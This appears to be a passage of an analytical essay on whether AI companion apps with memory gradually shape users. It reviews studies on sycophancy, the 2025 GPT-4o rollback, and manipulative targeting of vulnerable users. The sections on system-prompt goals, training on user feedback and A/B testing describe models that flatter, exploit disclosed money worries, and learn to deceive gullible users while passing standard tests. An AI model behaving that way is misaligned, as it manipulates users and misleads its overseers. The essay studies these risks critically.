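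By the end, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). Most people still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but the sycophantic chatbot reduced that preference by 0.37 points. It made no significant difference to how much time people spent with others or to their willingness to accept that they might be wrong.

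These effects are small. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary), was 0.20 for social satisfaction and 0.19 for the preference about advice. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.20 means that a randomly chosen person who had the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Nobody could see an effect this small in a single user, though it might matter across millions.

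Users felt more understood as the weeks went by, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the change must have been in the users. This supports the premise that users change, but it weakens the case for memory as the cause, since a chatbot can apparently become more important to someone without keeping any record of them.

In a shorter experiment in the same paper, 592 people had one conversation about a personal situation, then said how they expected a talk about it with a friend, partner or relative to go. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make themselves understood (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (*d* = 0.26). If Joan reacts the same way, she may not bother to raise the lateness with Beth. She then wouldn't hear Beth's side or tell the app about it, so the app's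 notes would stay one-sided too.

It is less clear whether sycophancy makes people think worse of each other. In a further study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. They also cite a 2026 experiment in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, in which one conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to consider their own part in a conflict.

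The choice of comparison may explain some of the disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues used a neutral chatbot as their baseline to separate the effect of affirmation from the effect of losing a challenge. Joan experiences both changes. On the first evening Robin asks how Beth might see the quarrel, but by the tenth it has stopped asking and started agreeing with Joan. Even if affirmation alone does little after one conversation, Joan might still come to judge Beth more harshly.

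People also tend to choose the agreeable version for themselves. When 500 people tried all three chatbots without knowing which was which, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They were more likely than the other participants to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

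### Liking it less and wanting it more

Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that people's response to warmth also changes over time. On the first day, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the detached ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points, partly because participants found the warm versions less engaging than before and partly because they found the detached ones more engaging.

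By contrast, participants grew sadder over the month when each week's conversations ended, and the increase was steeper with the warm versions. On average, users of the warm versions scored 6.0 points higher for this sadness than users of the detached ones. They also felt better understood, by 10.3 points, but that feeling faded over the weeks in both groups, and faster with the warm versions. At the end, users of the warm versions rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher. A single conversation had no such effect a month later, so repetition seems to matter. Moderately warm versions produced the strongest reactions, and the warmest put some people off.

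Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more over the month while liking it less. They describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern also found in addiction. Warm versions led to this pattern in about one additional person in 23, and warm versions combined with emotional topics in about one in 11. However, the study's design may have caused some of the rise in wanting, because sadness increased mainly in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose access.

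Warmth and sycophancy are also hard to separate in this trial. With the same steering vector, the rate of sycophantic answers on a standard test rose from 37% at the most detached setting tested to 89% at the warmest. Those settings spanned a range 50% wider than the one participants experienced. Users of the warm versions may therefore have been responding to agreement as much as to friendliness.

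### How large an effect should memory have?

A rough calculation shows why memory could influence people and still leave almost no trace in a trial. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a chatbot that is sycophantic by design with a neutral one, and social satisfaction fell by 0.20 standard deviations. Memory changes replies much less than that. In Meta's test of 14 models, a matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average. If the effect on people is proportional to the share of replies that become sycophantic, the expected change from adding memory is

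0.07 × 0.20 = 0.014 standard deviations.

Kirk and colleagues could estimate effects on emotional health to within about 0.05 standard deviations, so a trial of that size would probably miss an effect of 0.014. The largest increase that Jain and colleagues found, 45 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, implies an effect of 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.09, which such a trial would probably detect.

Nobody has tested whether the effect is proportional in this way, and the two trials measured different outcomes, so the calculation gives only a plausible order of magnitude. It also assumes that memory works by making replies more agreeable. Memory can also change what the conversation is about, as it did with CareCall, so an app that keeps bringing up Beth could influence Joan without agreeing with her more often.

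### Do people miss the notes or the model?

How users react when a company changes a companion can suggest what they were attached to. If the company replaces the model but keeps the stored notes, the companion should still feel like the same character to users who were attached mainly to what the notes record, but not to users who were attached mainly to the way the old model talked.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that active Replika users felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology.

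Harvard University's *Chatbot attachment issues* describes a later study by De Freitas and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which examined 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two chatbot updates. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which reportedly made ChatGPT colder and less sycophantic. Between the 30 days before each update and the 30 days after, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. Users said that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

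Harvard University's account does not mention what happened to the app's stored memories of users in either update. Replacing a model or blocking a kind of conversation doesn't alone delete those memories, so most users' memories were probably kept. If so, many users felt they had lost a companion even though everything it had recorded about them was still there.

Later events at OpenAI fit that reading. After protests, the company brought back GPT-4o, the model that GPT-5 had replaced, as an option, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. It then scheduled the model's final shutdown for February 2026. OpenAI said it had built GPT-4o's warmth into its newer models, but people with AI companions told Semafor, for *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*, that some users were mourning GPT-4o.

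Users place some value on the notes. *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a forum post summarizing an MIT Media Lab paper, describes people who try to restore an old personality from archived chats. Many of them see the companion as separate from the company and the model, so they believe it can be "trapped" or altered, and perhaps recovered. According to the summary, their distress depends more on how they interpret the technical change than on the change itself.

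The updates therefore suggest that the model's manner is a large part of what people value, but they can't show how much the notes add. Reddit posters are also unusually committed users who read and respond to each other's complaints, which could make a reaction look more widespread than it was. Grief at losing a companion also doesn't show that a user's opinions gradually changed. Joan might be heartbroken to lose Robin without having changed her mind about Beth.

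### Attachment, addiction and ordinary liking

Some psychologists think the field has been too quick to use terms like "attachment" and "addiction". Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached*, reports on a review of 12 studies by a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo. The team concludes that people can form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that these studies do not demonstrate true attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction.

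Their standard for attachment requires that a person want to stay close to someone, turn to them when distressed, use them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffer when separated from them. Addiction requires a loss of control, a habit that crowds out the rest of life, or continued use despite real harm. Liking a chatbot and using it every evening would meet neither standard.

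By this measure, Kirk and colleagues' evidence is incomplete. They asked about sadness at separation and about wanting to take problems to the chatbot between sessions, which is close to turning to it in distress. Their attachment questions did not test whether it served as a secure base. They also contrast their results with severe dependency, in which people pursue something despite harm to their well-being or livelihood. Because a month of conversations brought no discernible benefit, they suggest that the more likely problem is heavy use crowding out healthier activities.

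Other researchers are more willing to speak of addiction. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish escapist roleplay, pseudosocial companions and "epistemic rabbit holes". Much of the disagreement seems to be about how strict the criteria for addiction should be. The review is not definitive either. It covers only 12 studies, is not presented as exhaustive, and relies on a selection reconstructed after the records of the original search were lost.

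The influence loop doesn't depend on who is right, though, because a reply can change someone's mind even if they are neither attached nor addicted to the app. Joan could pick up a harsher view of Beth from ten pleasant conversations with an app she would happily delete.

A more serious objection is that people notice when a chatbot steers them and push back. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults talk for a month with a companion called Day, which had a hidden goal for each conversation and kept a profile of each user. Participants set limits, changed the subject and tested it with nonsense, and the researchers concluded that control passed back and forth from one message to the next. The study is small and based largely on interviews. People can also resist only what they notice, and it is easier to notice a chatbot insisting on a topic than one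 agreeing a little too readily.

Accounts from real companion users are richer but harder to interpret. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyzes 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to be by or about teenagers. Users described comfort and practice for difficult conversations, but also dependence and trouble at school. The researchers argue that memory gives such a relationship "a shared past". However, the posters were self-selected, and the researchers did not vary what the companions remembered.

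Studies that follow users over time have the same difficulty. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that the Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 Replika users showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in the year after they first mentioned the app, relative to similar users. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) links emotional use of companions to lower well-being among people with few social contacts. These correlations don't show whether replies change users, because growing loneliness may lead people to use a companion, and an event such as a divorce could cause both the loneliness and the use. Comparing similar users helps only with the differences that researchers have measured.

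The experiments are reasonable evidence that a chatbot's manner changes some of what people feel and want, usually by a small amount. There is much less evidence that memory adds to this effect. The main findings are that people disclosed more to CareCall and that Kirk and colleagues' participants slightly changed how they saw their chatbot and AI in general.

Little is known about how long any of these changes last. Ibrahim and colleagues measured effects over three weeks and say it remains open whether they would grow or level off with longer use. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper about AI and mental health support, notes that most studies in that field are still short and seldom include a follow-up. When researchers did follow people up, earlier improvements had often shrunk or disappeared. Unwelcome changes might also fade once someone stops using the chatbot, but a companion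 app's user may talk to it again the next evening.

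## What could push the loop toward influence when weights are fixed

Joan may well talk to Robin again tomorrow evening, so even a small change in her could carry over into the next conversation. That alone doesn't push her in a consistent direction, since Robin's replies might feed her resentment of Beth one week and calm it the next, with little overall effect. The loop is more worrying if something favors changes that make an app look successful, such as users returning more often or rating replies more highly.

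A model with fixed weights seems unable to learn to influence its users. When a user comes back after a reply that took her side, the weights stay the same, so the model learns nothing from her return. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive to change her may be present, but there is no learning process through which the model could discover it.

This objection is right about Joan's ten evenings, but it leaves out what happened before them and what happens outside the model. A slot machine also learns nothing from the person playing it, but its maker may have chosen its sounds and payouts because earlier players spent longer at machines that had them. Robin's behavior toward Joan could likewise have been selected because of how other people responded, through the model's training or the company's product tests. Selection may also happen when Joan keeps the replies she likes and when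 the software saves some remarks and not others.

### A goal in the system prompt

One sentence in a system prompt can give a model a reason to pressure a user, even if the model learns nothing from her. Jiang, Li and colleagues tested this in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) with 15 models acting as customer-service assistants. They first had each model recommend one of two options in everyday situations, then told it to get the customer to take the option it had not recommended. In one case, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it.

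To see whether models single out vulnerable people, the researchers paired each message of this kind with one in which the customer says that money is not an issue. They counted the replies that used the customer's situation to push the company's option, and calculated

targeting = (rise among vulnerable customers) − (rise among the others),

where each rise is the increase that follows when the researchers add the goal. Suppose the goal raised the rate from 2% to 20% for customers short of money and from 1% to 9% for the rest. Targeting would then be 18 − 8 = 10 points. The actual average for the nine open-source models was 10.4 points for money worries and 6.7 for anxiety. Customers who said they had nobody to talk to were no more likely to face such pressure. But when models did exploit that disclosure, their most common tactic was to offer to be someone the customer could rely on.

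A model with fixed weights can therefore still use what a person has disclosed to steer them. The experiment used single messages and no memory store, and it did not measure whether anyone followed the advice. It also doesn't show that any companion company gives its model such a goal, though Joan can't read Robin's system prompt to check.

### Habits from earlier training

A model could also acquire this kind of behavior in training, without anyone asking for it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to show how in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. They then trained the model to give more replies like the approved ones and fewer like the rejected ones, and repeated the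 cycle with each new version.

In the therapy task, users described a temptation such as drug use or theft. When all the users approved of encouragement, the model learned to give it within a few cycles. The researchers then made most users approve of sensible advice instead. Only 2% still rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged those users and gave appropriate advice to the rest.

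Even a small group of users can affect which model training favors. Suppose 2% of users approve only of encouragement and 98% only of good advice. A model that gives everyone good advice gets 98% approval, and one that encourages everyone gets 2%. A model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the response it approves of gets 100%. The ratings include no penalty for harming the 2%, so training favors this last model.

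The cue in this experiment was the background information at the start of the conversation. In a companion app, a stored profile could supply the same kind of cue. A note such as "Joan likes it when Robin takes her side" might mark her as someone who rewards agreement, and a model trained on many other people could respond to that without being trained on her conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's memory function could allow harmful behavior that appears only with one user's profile. They didn't test a memory store, so the link to stored profiles is an inference.

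Another of their tasks came closer to an influence loop. Simulated users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as trying smoking, and those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the chatbot's later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead and so raised its later ratings. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, and each conversation had only two exchanges. When they tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and the models did not become significantly more harmful.

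The behavior was hard to remove or detect. Adding safety examples had little effect, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations often helped, but in a ticket-booking task it led the model to talk users out of booking instead of lying that a booking had succeeded. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A company that tested Robin without realistic user profiles might therefore miss the problem.

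### Training on real reactions

The evidence from real users is less dramatic. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta trained a chatbot on the heart emojis that users of Meta AI add to replies they love. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of replies. The researchers trained one model to predict which replies would receive a heart, then used its predictions, along with scores for helpfulness and safety, to train the chatbot. They compared three versions in a live test with at least a million prompts each:

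| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. This suggests that this kind of training has the most effect in emotional conversations, the main business of companion apps. The 28% is a relative increase, though, from about 0.10% of replies to 0.13%.

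The "bye" column shows that such training can teach a chatbot to end conversations rather than prolong them. Training favored whatever earned hearts, and people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes when the user had only just arrived. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues did not test whether the replies changed the people who liked them, and the model that predicted hearts was given at most ten turns of conversation and no long-term notes.

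Ratings can favor replies that are worse than a cheerful goodbye. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude that might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, including some in which the chatbot labeled somebody in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic", as Robin might do with Beth. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Training on these ratings could therefore make such replies more common, although the study measured the potential for harm and seldom observed actual harm.

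Not all feedback has this bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one in three sets of human judgments. The margin was 10.6 points in one set, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. When users made mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points among visitors to a public site that compares chatbots, but −2.3 points in a set that sampled people from five countries to study diverse values. So training on human preferences doesn't have to reward a model for siding with Joan. Much seems to depend on who gives the ratings and what they think they are rating.

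A developer can also introduce the bias while trying to make a character kind. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness, and the rule for supportiveness rewarded replies to users that "validate their views". They trained a small model on each rule and on its opposite. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the rules that rewarded the values and 36.9% with their opposites. For supportiveness, the gap was 6 points. The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, so the result shows a possible mechanism but not how often it occurs. Companion companies have an obvious reason to train for supportiveness, but the study did not examine their models.

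### How OpenAI released a sycophantic model

The best-documented real case is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday, April 27, to reduce the problem and began returning users to the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

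OpenAI was more cautious about memory, writing that "in some cases, user memory contributes to exacerbating the effects of sycophancy", but that "we don't have evidence that it broadly increases it". The Decoder reported at the time that the memory feature had made the effect even stronger, leaving out both of OpenAI's qualifications. OpenAI published no figures on memory, so its statement supports only the claim that memory worsened sycophancy in some conversations.

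The decision to release the update was a further stage of selection. OpenAI had run an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. The measures included ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. It released the update because users who tried the model seemed to like it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

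Two articles also report that return visits mattered, but both draw on the same *New York Times* investigation, so they do not independently confirm each other. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* cites four employees who said that users of the test version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back to it daily. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of success.

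### Product tests as an outer loop

A/B testing resembles the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, which compared whole learners and kept the best. A company compares versions of its app and releases the winner to everyone. The versions can share the same model weights and differ only in their prompts or memory rules. Suppose one version of Robin's app saves users' grievances and another saves mostly neutral facts. If people return more often to the first, the company may keep it without knowing why they returned.

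Such tests can detect effects that are far too small for any user to notice. Suppose 50,000 people use each version, and 40% of one group and 41% of the other return the next day. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.40 × 0.60/50,000 + 0.41 × 0.59/50,000) ≈ 0.0031,

so the one-point gap is about 3.2 standard errors, large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The experiments on sycophancy and memory found mostly small effects on people, but a company with many users could still select for effects of that size.

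A company can even select chatbot versions without a live test. Han and colleagues used their model to predict how much each of ten earlier versions of the chatbot changed the rate of hearts, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual test results. They suggest using the predictions, together with checks on safety and accuracy, to block any version that would receive fewer hearts.

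The comparison with an outer loop is limited because Krueger and colleagues' algorithm copied winners automatically and often, while a company usually has only a few candidates and its managers can reject the winner. A higher return rate also doesn't prove that an app has changed anyone, since people may come back to an app that remembers their sister's cello exam because it is more useful. The GPT-4o case shows that a large company released a more sycophantic model partly because of good test results. It is an inference that companion companies choose memory rules in the same way, and a further inference that the winning rules work by changing users.

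### When the user does the selecting

Many chatbots let users ask for another version of a reply. If Joan dislikes Robin's answer, she can keep asking until she gets one she prefers. The rejected replies typically drop out of the conversation, and the model continues from the one she kept.

Suppose 30% of Robin's possible replies take Joan's side, and she rerolls up to twice to get one that does. The chance that the reply she ends up with takes her side is

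1 − (1 − 0.3)³ = 0.657.

The conversation will therefore show Robin siding with her about 66% of the time, although the model's tendency is still 30%. If the app summarizes that conversation, its notes will describe a companion that usually takes her side, and later replies may follow that pattern without any change to the weights. These numbers are invented, and the effect on later sessions depends on the app storing the companion's replies or something derived from them, as MemoryBank does.

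Some people build the record themselves. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users with severe attachment wrote long system prompts and "memory files" containing the chatbot's name, anniversaries and a shared history, to keep the same partner from one session to the next. In over half of the cases, they described the relationship as real rather than roleplay. These users are preserving a character they like, but the study doesn't show whether they also edit out its disagreements over time.

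Ratings can persist too, but they may affect users other than the person who gave them. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that when a model is retrained on user feedback, a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can spread false information to everyone who uses the model. Unless the app also stores Joan's thumbs-up as her preference, it counts only toward training the model that all users share.

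Joan selects for what she wants in the moment, which is different from what the company measures. She might reroll a flattering reply because she wants an honest one, or delete the note about Beth after they make up. Her choices push the loop toward agreement only when she wants agreement, and they raise the app's measured success only if getting what she wants makes her return, rate replies highly or pay.

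### What the write step favors

The software that writes the notes selects what is important using criteria that can favor some kinds of material, even if nobody has compared their effects on users. ZifaMem, for example, favors emotional sessions, so it would keep more about Joan's quarrels with Beth than about their lunches.

A forgetting rule can strengthen this bias. Suppose Joan talks at length whenever Robin mentions a quarrel but says little about lunches, so the app recalls the note about the quarrel eight times and the one about lunch three times. Under MemoryBank's formula, their strengths are 9 and 4. A week after each was last in use, the scores are

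*e*^(−7/9) ≈ 0.46 for the quarrel, and *e*^(−7/4) ≈ 0.17 for the lunch.

The software is now more likely to forget the lunch. If the subjects that keep Joan talking also keep her upset, the rule will favor upsetting notes, even though its designers only wanted to imitate human memory.

A small bias in the notes may have a large effect on the replies, because a short profile can make a model more sycophantic than a whole conversation does. The few lines the write step chooses could therefore affect the replies more than everything else Joan said that evening.

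However, a rule that favors emotional or frequently used notes does not necessarily make the app more successful, since those notes might bore Joan or drive her away. The rule supports the premise only if the company chose or adjusted it because users came back more, which would again be selection by product test. Companion app companies disclose too little about their rules for outsiders to know whether this happened.

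### Why a lasting record rewards early investment

Krueger and colleagues designed context swapping so that no learner could change one environment and benefit from that change later. A companion app with memory does roughly the opposite by keeping the same user, character and record together for months, so if the app changes Joan early on, it can benefit in later conversations with her.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a user spends 10 minutes every evening with version A of an app. Version B asks her probing questions about her friendships for the first three evenings, which she finds tiring, so she stays for only 8 minutes each time. But the app stores what she says and she gets used to telling it about her quarrels, so after that she stays for 12 minutes every evening.

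| | First evening | Thirty evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 10 minutes | 30 × 10 = 300 minutes |
| Version B | 8 minutes | 3 × 8 + 27 × 12 = 348 minutes |

A one-day test would favor version A, while a one-month test would favor version B. If the company moved every user to a different version each evening, B would lose its advantage, because its early questions would benefit whichever version the user used next.

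None of these studies tested this argument by comparing apps with and without lasting memory to see whether selection favored such investments. The argument also assumes that the company measures success over weeks, since a test that counts only today's ratings would miss the benefit. Some of the benefit would exist even if the app kept no notes, because Joan remembers her earlier conversations. The notes add to that benefit by letting the app return to the subjects that worked.

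After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But a company that judges its app by how users behave months later can also unintentionally select for slow changes in the users themselves.

A lasting relationship can also reward good behavior. A shopkeeper has more reason to be honest with a regular customer than with a tourist, because the regular can stop coming. If Joan came to think that Robin had damaged her friendship with Beth, she might cancel her subscription, and that would count as a failure in a month-long test. Memory makes early investments more valuable whether they help or harm her. The main danger is changes that keep her coming back and that she either doesn't notice or doesn't blame on the app.

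### Models that resist the pressure

Some models react very little to these pressures. Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.1 became little or no more agreeable when given a profile of the user. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies, whatever the instruction. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it in 31% of replies when openly told to, but did so less often with customers who had money worries than with those who didn't. It advised one customer who was short of money not to pay for the seat selection it was supposed to sell.

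These results are good evidence that models trained on human approval can resist this pressure. But newer models are not necessarily better. The newest Gemini model in Jiang and colleagues' experiment targeted money worries by 21.6 points, about twice the average for the open-source models. The tests also used single replies, so they can't show whether a resistant model would stay resistant after months with the same user and a growing record.

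A companion company must also want such a model. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which quotes the *New York Times*, reports that after OpenAI made ChatGPT safer, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 and told employees that the new version wasn't connecting with users. One of his goals was to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI could meet that goal in many harmless ways, but a company under that pressure has a reason to doubt a less agreeable model even when it works as intended.

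## When adapting to a person becomes objectionable influence

A companion app can change its users without wronging them. If Beth got Joan to enjoy running, or persuaded her to forgive a difficult brother, most people would consider that a benefit of friendship, even though it changed what Joan wants. Krueger and colleagues likewise hold that auto-induced distributional shift is neither good nor bad in itself, and they don't want designers to prevent preference changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

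They judge whether a shift is desirable by whether it fits the system's intended goal. This works for a collision alarm, because everyone agrees on its goal. Joan and the company may have different goals for a companion app, and Joan's may change between March and May.

### Whose judgment counts when preferences change?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what an AI system should aim for when it can change the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. In one of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. When she later tells it to ignore this and order fast food, the assistant has to disobey either her earlier instruction or her new one.

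Most methods for training AI systems assume that a person has one reward function, which scores each action by how good it seems to her. Carroll and colleagues instead give her a separate function *R*<sub>c</sub> for each state of mind *c*. Anyone using this approach must then decide which functions' scores to add up.

Their main example concerns Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist, and its numbers also fit Joan. Suppose that on the first evening she wants Robin to be fair to Beth. She would score an even-handed reply at 10 and a reply that simply takes her side at −100. But one evening of side-taking changes her, and she then scores side-taking at 100 and even-handedness at −100. These are the totals for ten evenings:

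| Whose scores count | Robin always takes Joan's side | Robin is always even-handed |
|---|---|---|
| Joan as she was on the first evening | 10 × (−100) = −1,000 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| Joan as she is on each evening | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| Joan as she is at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 10 × 10 = 100 |

Over ten evenings, only the earlier Joan objects to side-taking. Over two evenings, the present Joan objects as well, because her evening-by-evening total is 0 for side-taking and 20 for even-handedness. The later Joan still prefers side-taking, by 200 to 20.

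Following the earlier self protects Joan from being persuaded to want new things, but it can also stop her from outgrowing old wants. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learned his preferences when he approved of his own unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if he was about to question them. Following the earlier self can also make the later one miserable. Derek, a character they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, has always wanted to be a poet, but he hates the life after an assistant turns him into one.

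The argument for following Joan's present preferences is that her present self has to live through the evening. Respecting an adult's autonomy usually means respecting what she wants now, including fast food. But a system that adds up her satisfaction over many evenings can gain by making her easier to please. In Joan's case, the gains make up for one bad evening by the third evening. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people who can change once and not change back. If the change raises average satisfaction in the long run, a system that looks far enough ahead will always do best by causing it. Considering only tonight's satisfaction doesn't solve the problem, since clickbait gets a click now but reduces trust later.

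Later selves often do know better, as when someone thanks a friend years afterwards for an unwelcome truth. But the app may have shaped the later self who judges it. With the numbers above, a single evening of side-taking is enough to win the later Joan's approval. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training chatbots, on people's ratings of finished replies, comes close to using the later self's approval as the standard, which may help explain why such training can reward flattery.

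The scores alone can't determine which self to trust. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but after exercising she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Her scores are identical to Bob's, yet many people would say that the trainer helped Diana and that the recommender wronged Bob. A formula that uses only the scores has to treat the two cases alike, so the difference must lie in something else, such as what changed or how the change came about.

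Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for an AI system, including serving the preferences a person would have developed without the system. They find that each goal either allows objectionable influence or rules out too much. The most cautious goal permits influence only if every version of the person prefers it to the system doing nothing. This would stop Robin from always taking Joan's side, but it would also stop Diana's trainer. "Doing nothing" is also hard to define for a companion. It could mean that Robin stays silent, replies without the notes, or never existed.

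Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no perfect rule, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without one.

### The best case for a companion that adapts

In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) approach the problem through psychology. Socioaffective alignment means fitting an AI system to a person's goals while accounting for how the two affect each other over time. The corresponding failure, which they call "social reward hacking", occurs when a system uses social cues to shape someone's preferences in ways that raise a short-term measure, such as conversation length or ratings, but harm their long-term well-being. They suspect this may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people can at least recognize and resist an outside attacker.

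They propose three basic psychological needs as a standard: competence, autonomy and relatedness, the sense of being connected to others. For Joan, competence would include being able to sort out a quarrel herself, even if that is less pleasant than being told she was right. Autonomy would mean that her opinion of Beth is her own. Relatedness would depend on whether Robin adds to her friendships or replaces them. These needs can conflict, and the paper gives no formula for weighing them against each other.

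Kirk and colleagues also explain that relationships between people have continuity, that each person's behavior affects the other, and that neither person is easy to replace. A companion that forgot Joan every night could offer little of this. Psychiatric Times (2026) describes the appeal of a system that can "get you" without explanation, but warns that this may deepen emotional dependence. Muldoon and Parke, though severe critics, accept that companions may offer cheap, accessible support and help relieve loneliness.

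Users also do some of the shaping. In *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), people in romantic relationships with AI characters generally say they direct the relationship through prompts. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) finds that some users prefer to customize a companion, while others prefer to discover its character as they go. The strongest defense of companion apps therefore rests on the case of an adult who knows she is talking to software, wrote the persona herself, can read the notes, and finds her life better for it. She might reasonably ask why anyone else should object if she has changed.

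Muldoon and Parke object that a company can profit from prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve, which they call the "engagement–wellbeing paradox". They also emphasize that the relationship is unequal, because only the user can be hurt, while the developer can alter the character or add charges without her consent. They acknowledge that the interests of company and user overlap up to a point. Their argument is a good reason to distrust a company's account of what is good for its users, but it doesn't show that a particular user is worse off.

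### Four tests

One obvious test is whether the user endorses the change both before and after it happens. This rules out changing Bob, because he would have refused beforehand. But it also rules out what Diana's trainer does, and if Charlie resists changing, it rules out changing his unhealthy thoughts.

Later approval alone is weak evidence that an influence was acceptable, though regret is a good sign that something went wrong. Sharma and colleagues found examples of both reactions in their study of Claude conversations. In one group of about 50 cases, people sent messages that the chatbot had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many regretted it at once, some saying "It wasn't me". In another group of about 50, people came to believe things like elaborate conspiracy theories and seemed to act on them, for instance by ending relationships. Most of this second group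 said they still believed these things and didn't express regret.

Joan's approval would mean more if she gave it knowing how the change came about. Suppose she learned that Robin had used the phrase "taken for granted" before she did. The influence would look much like a friend's insight if she thought the phrase over and still found it accurate, but not if she felt tricked. Kirk and colleagues suggest a similar test when they call for systems that help users notice patterns they "would not reflectively endorse if made aware of them".

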